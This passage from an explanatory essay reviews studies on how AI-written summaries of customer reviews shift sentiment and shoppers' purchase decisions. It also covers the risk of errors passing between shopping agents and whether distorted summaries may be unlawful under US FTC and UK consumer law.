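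In the first part, six models summarised 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews, one text at a time. GPT-4o mini then labelled each text and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. A difference between the two labels counted as a change in framing. This happened in about 22% of review summaries and 30% of interview summaries, an average of 26.42%. The reviews were unusually long, at about 2,200 tokens each.

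Some of these changes may be labelling errors. In a test on 500 reviews, GPT-4o mini's label matched the category implied by the customer's star rating 92% of the time. If it mislabelled 8% of reviews and 8% of summaries independently, the two labels would differ about 15% of the time even if no summary had changed the tone. Three of the six models had measured rates of change of 14.5% to 16% for reviews. But a review that is hard to label is likely to have a summary that is hard to label too, so the errors are probably not independent and probably cause differences less than 15% of the time.

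A changed label also doesn't always mean a worse summary. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, describes a long review that begins by calling a tablet fun and useful, then lists its faults and ends with the customer returning it. GPT-4o mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative. The summary left out some of the praise but kept the customer's verdict.

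The summaries did not generally make reviews more positive, although UC San Diego's announcement, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, attributes the effect on shoppers to positive framing. The earlier version gives the direction of each change for four of the models. The table totals these changes for the Amazon reviews.

| Share of summaries | More favourable than the review | Less favourable than the review | Changed to positive |
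|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.9% | 8.1% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.5% | 8.0% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.6% | 7.3% | 3.9% |
| Phi-3 mini | 10.7% | 23.8% | 3.8% |

Three models made reviews sound more favourable about as often as less favourable, and Phi-3 mini mostly toned down praise. The most common change for every model was from positive to neutral. Only about 4% of summaries turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one.

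For the second part of the study, the researchers recruited 70 people and tested only examples with extreme changes in framing. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that participants said they would buy the product in 83.7% of cases after reading the summaries and 52.3% after reading the original reviews. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more after reading the summaries.

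The "32%" is therefore the difference between two rounded percentages, 84% and 52%, and should read "32 percentage points". In relative terms, people were about 60% more likely to buy.

The researchers chose extreme examples, so the result can't be the effect of a typical AI summary. If 4% of summaries turn a review positive, and each of those raises purchases by 31 points, the average effect over all summaries is just over 1 point. Even this estimate could be too high, because it relies on the effect measured in those extreme cases and leaves out the summaries that made reviews less favourable.

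Nobody in the experiment read an accurate summary of the same reviews, so it also can't separate the effect of the change in tone from the effect of reading a short, tidy summary. The change in tone probably explains most of a gap this large, but the study doesn't show how much. Each summary covered a single review. A shop's summary covers hundreds or thousands, so one misread review would usually matter much less.

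According to ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy*, the participants behind the 52% figure chose between two makers of products such as kettles and video doorbells. If they had to choose one, about half would pick each maker when nothing favoured either. The figure would then show that a falsely positive summary makes people prefer a product to its rival, but not that it makes them buy something they would otherwise have gone without.

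When a reviewer of their paper asked how much distortion it takes to change a decision, Alessa and colleagues replied that this is still unknown. But their experiment shows that turning a lukewarm or bad review into a good one can change what people say they would buy.

The researchers tried 18 methods of preventing these changes, and none worked for every model and problem. Telling Llama 3 8B not to alter the sentiment of the Amazon reviews made little difference: the rate of changes was 15.2% with the instruction and 14.5% without it. Making negative words less likely as the model wrote gave the lowest rate, 13.6%, but could also soften genuine complaints. The models tested were old or small, so current ones may follow such instructions better.

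### Positive and negative versions of the same summary

The experiment by Wang and colleagues with 278 people, published in September 2026, is a better test of slant because everyone saw a summary. Participants imagined buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. For each product, they first read the description, then either Amazon's AI summary or four customer reviews, and then the other. After each step, they rated their attitude to the product and how likely they were to buy it on five-point scales.

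The researchers wrote the positive and negative summaries by reversing the judgements in a real one. For example, one version said customers praised the camera's picture quality, and the other said they raised concerns about it. Both versions covered the same features in the same order, so any difference in their effect came from the slant.

On average, a summary moved attitudes by 0.64 points and purchase intentions by 0.61 points in the direction it leaned. The table combines estimates from the study's statistical model to show the large differences behind these averages.

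| Average shift towards the summary | Attitude | Purchase intention |
|---|---|---|
| Negative summary, before the reviews | 1.48 | 1.35 |
| Negative summary, after the reviews | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Positive summary, before the reviews | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Positive summary, after the reviews | 0.16 | 0.21 |

A negative summary that people read first had about five times the effect of a positive one. Part of this difference may be a ceiling effect. If the product description had already given people a good impression, they had more room to move down the scale than up. But the result suggests that a false or exaggerated complaint, such as the headphone coder's 9.25%, could deter shoppers more than exaggerated praise attracts them.

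Order matters because shops usually put the summary above the reviews. Customer reviews had about the same influence whether people read them before or after the summary, but the summary had much less influence on people who had already read the reviews. When the two disagreed, people moved about 0.67 points further towards the reviews than when the two agreed, while the summary's influence grew by only about 0.08 points. Shoppers can therefore recover from a misleading summary only by reading some of the reviews.

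Between 46% and 60% of ratings stayed the same after people read the summary, depending on the question and on whether the summary agreed with the reviews. People also tended to underestimate the summary's influence. In about 28% of cases, the summary moved a person's rating more than the reviews did, but that person ranked the reviews as more helpful. The reverse happened in about 5% of cases. Shoppers may therefore understate how much they rely on AI summaries when asked.

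The distortions were again extreme, since coding errors would rarely reverse every judgement in a paragraph. Wang and colleagues note that real summaries are more measured than the altered versions in their experiment. Participants also had no money at stake and saw only four reviews, all positive or all negative. The most direct test of the errors in the headphone example would compare a summary that reported a complaint in 5% of reviews with one that reported it in 9.25%, but neither this experiment nor the San Diego one did this.

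### Real purchases on a car-sales website

An experiment on a car-sales website in Asia comes closest to separating the effect of showing a summary from the effect of its slant. In *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, Choi, Ghose and colleagues randomly assigned 152,634 users to seven versions of the site between November 2024 and August 2025, with 21,000 to 23,000 people in each group. One version had no review summary, three had summaries of the car's strengths and weaknesses, and three had summaries of its strengths only. Labels attributed some summaries to AI and some to a human editor, and the rest had no attribution.

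| Summary | Label | Requests to consult a dealer | Purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1,741 | 60 |
| Strengths and weaknesses | None | 1,752 | 70 |
| Strengths and weaknesses | Human editor | 1,709 | 97 |
| Strengths and weaknesses | AI | 2,164 | 38 |
| Strengths only | None | 1,934 | 85 |
| Strengths only | Human editor | 1,905 | 110 |
| Strengths only | AI | 1,768 | 87 |

Purchases rose from 60 without a summary to 70 with an unlabelled summary of strengths and weaknesses, a difference that could easily be chance. They rose to 85 when the unlabelled summary left out the weaknesses, which could also be chance. But when summaries were labelled as AI-generated, leaving out the weaknesses more than doubled purchases, from 38 to 87, and chance is very unlikely to explain that.

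Choi, Ghose and colleagues suggest that people expect AI to have processed a large number of reviews, so they find the strengths and weaknesses it lists more credible. The strengths make a car worth asking about, but the weaknesses weigh heavily when the buyer is about to spend around $62,000. In line with this, the AI label reduced purchases more for cars with more reviews. But the experiment didn't measure what buyers believed, so this explanation remains a theory.

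The version with weaknesses may not be more accurate than the one without. The cars had an average rating of 4.4 out of 5, yet the sample summary gives two sentences each to strengths and weaknesses, with no indication of how many customers mentioned either. If only a few owners complained about maintenance costs, giving that complaint half the space would exaggerate it. The experiment shows that including weaknesses can affect purchases, but not which version led people to buy the right car.

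### Hotel guests and Amazon sales

Guests' ratings after a stay partly indicate whether a summary helped them choose well. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI hotel review summaries may make booking easier*, describes a study by Yujie Wang, Ziqiong Zhang and others, published in *Tourism Management* in August 2026. Ctrip, an online travel agency, began adding AI summaries to hotel pages in late 2023, at different times in different cities. The researchers compared changes in ratings at hotels that already had summaries with changes over the same period at hotels that did not yet have them. For example, if ratings fell by 0.15 stars in the first group and 0.05 in the second, the researchers would attribute a fall of 0.10 stars to the summaries.

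In the five cities the researchers studied, guests' ratings fell and became more varied after the summaries appeared. The researchers interpret this as guests being less satisfied with their decision to book. In a separate randomised experiment, positively slanted summaries raised people's expectations of a trip, so an ordinary stay could disappoint them. The summaries had little effect on expectations about facts such as distance, which travellers can check on a map.

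The Ctrip comparison measured the effect of introducing summaries, whether accurate or not. The randomised experiment tested the effect of slant, but on expectations before a trip, not satisfaction afterwards. Slanted summaries could plausibly have caused the lower ratings, but neither half of the study shows this by itself.

The summaries may also have changed who wrote reviews. Nordqvist also describes a study of Tripadvisor hotels in Singapore, where the number of new reviews fell by an estimated 27.5% after AI summaries appeared. The fall was larger among reviews with high ratings. If the same happened on Ctrip, average ratings could have fallen without guests becoming less satisfied.

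This would also affect later summaries. Suppose the headphones would have received 10,000 reviews, including 500 battery complaints, but the summary deterred 27.5% of the reviewers from posting, all of them satisfied customers. The share of reviews with battery complaints would then rise from 5% to 6.9% (500 of 7,250), although no more batteries had failed. A later summary could report that share accurately and still give shoppers a worse impression of the product.

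Sales data from Amazon also suggest that summaries affect buying decisions. Zhai and Ching cite two earlier studies, one by Wang and Wang, as evidence that introducing AI summaries raises purchase rates and leads people to look at more listings instead of reading more reviews. Accurate summaries may also raise purchases by helping people find products they like, so the increase doesn't show that the summaries misled anyone.

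Zhai and Ching's own results are more informative about distortion, because they compare products that all received summaries. Products with poor credibility grades rose in the sales rankings, while those that Amazon sells itself fell by about 10%. But a product can fall in the rankings without selling less, if its competitors sell more.

Summaries don't always have a measurable effect. In another controlled experiment, people estimated product prices and made simulated purchases with and without AI summaries of customer reviews. The summaries made no significant difference to the accuracy of their price estimates or the time they took. People with a negative view of AI took longer when there was a summary, perhaps because they didn't trust it. This result doesn't rule out a small benefit, and the experiment didn't test the effect of inaccurate summaries.

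### When another agent reads the summary

The reader of a summary may increasingly be a shopping agent that compares products for a customer. These agents can respond very strongly to product information on a page. In a 2025 experiment, higher ratings made agents 30 to 80 percentage points more likely to select a product in 14 of 17 models. It is sensible to favour a product with a good rating, but this sensitivity means that an error in the rating or summary could easily determine which product the agent chooses.

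Agents also respond to cues that should matter less. PsyPost's *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* describes a game in which people or models chose between baskets of hidden prizes. Models were more easily misled than people when the researchers marked an option as the default, suggested it or highlighted it. In *Bias Beware* (2025), Filandrianos, Dimitriou and colleagues found that cognitive biases made models' product recommendations highly unpredictable. A summary that opens with a complaint could therefore influence an agent more than the number of complaints justifies, although neither study tested review summaries in this way.

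The headphone example shows how an error could pass from one agent to another. The first agent reports that 9.25% of reviews describe a battery failure. The second has instructions to exclude anything above 8%, so it removes the headphones from the list before the customer sees them. A person who saw the summary could have checked the complaints, but the customer has no reason to check a product that never appeared.

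A shared limit would also make the error affect more people. With limits spread evenly from 0% to 20%, the error misled roughly a fifth of shoppers. If a popular agent applied the same 8% limit to everyone, it would hide the headphones from all its users. Letting each customer set a limit would reduce the number of people misled, but not the error itself.

However, an agent could check a summary more thoroughly than most people would. Suppose it reads 100 random reviews from the 925 marked as complaints and finds that 49 describe a battery failure within a year. It can then estimate that about 450 of the 925 were marked correctly, or 4.5% of all reviews. Adding the 50 complaints that the first agent missed would bring the share to 5%, still well below the limit. The second agent would need access to the individual reviews and their labels, and would have to read the reviews correctly. If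 it used the same model as the first agent, it might repeat the same mistakes.

### When a distorted summary is unlawful

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a statement, omission or practice as deceptive if it meets three conditions:

- It is likely to mislead consumers.
- The consumers it would mislead are acting reasonably.
- It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect their decisions.

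The test covers omissions, so a summary can be deceptive even if every sentence in it is true. The company doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone. For most shoppers on the headphone page, changing 5% to 6% would probably not be material, but leaving out reports that the battery catches fire almost certainly would be.

Quan and Shen argue that Tripadvisor's hotel summaries may meet all three conditions, because they were more positive than the reviews and many consumers rely on reviews and AI summaries. They presented this argument at an FTC conference, but it is their own view, not the agency's. Evidence that people read summaries doesn't show that a gap in average sentiment changes their decisions. The San Diego experiment is better evidence of materiality, but only for summaries that turn a bad or lukewarm review into a good one. To make a strong case against a particular summary, an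 investigator would need to identify the complaints it left out or softened and show that they matter to buyers.

The FTC also has a rule against fake or false consumer reviews, in force since October 2024. It mainly covers reviews and testimonials themselves, so the general test for deception seems a better fit for a slanted summary of genuine reviews.

The UK has a more specific law, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which bans businesses from publishing consumer reviews, or "consumer review information", in a misleading way. The Act defines this information as anything derived from or influenced by consumer reviews. The definition doesn't mention AI, but it is broad enough to cover an AI-written summary of reviews. The banned practice is on a list of those that are unfair in all circumstances, so the authorities don't have to prove that a misleading summary was likely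 to change anyone's decision. They would still have to show that the summary was misleading, and a figure of 6% instead of 5% might not be enough.

The same Act requires businesses to take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent the publication of false or misleading review information. It doesn't specify a maximum error rate or a way to test summaries. A shop would have some evidence of reasonable steps if it had measured its coder's errors on a random sample of reviews and corrected the reported shares. Checking only that every sentence has a supporting review would be weaker evidence, because that check can't detect complaints the summary left out.

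China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, and the EU's AI Act also has transparency rules for such content. A label shows that AI wrote a summary, but not whether the summary is accurate. The car-sales experiment suggests that a label can also change how seriously people take the complaints in a summary, so labelling a summary that exaggerates a complaint could make the exaggeration more harmful.
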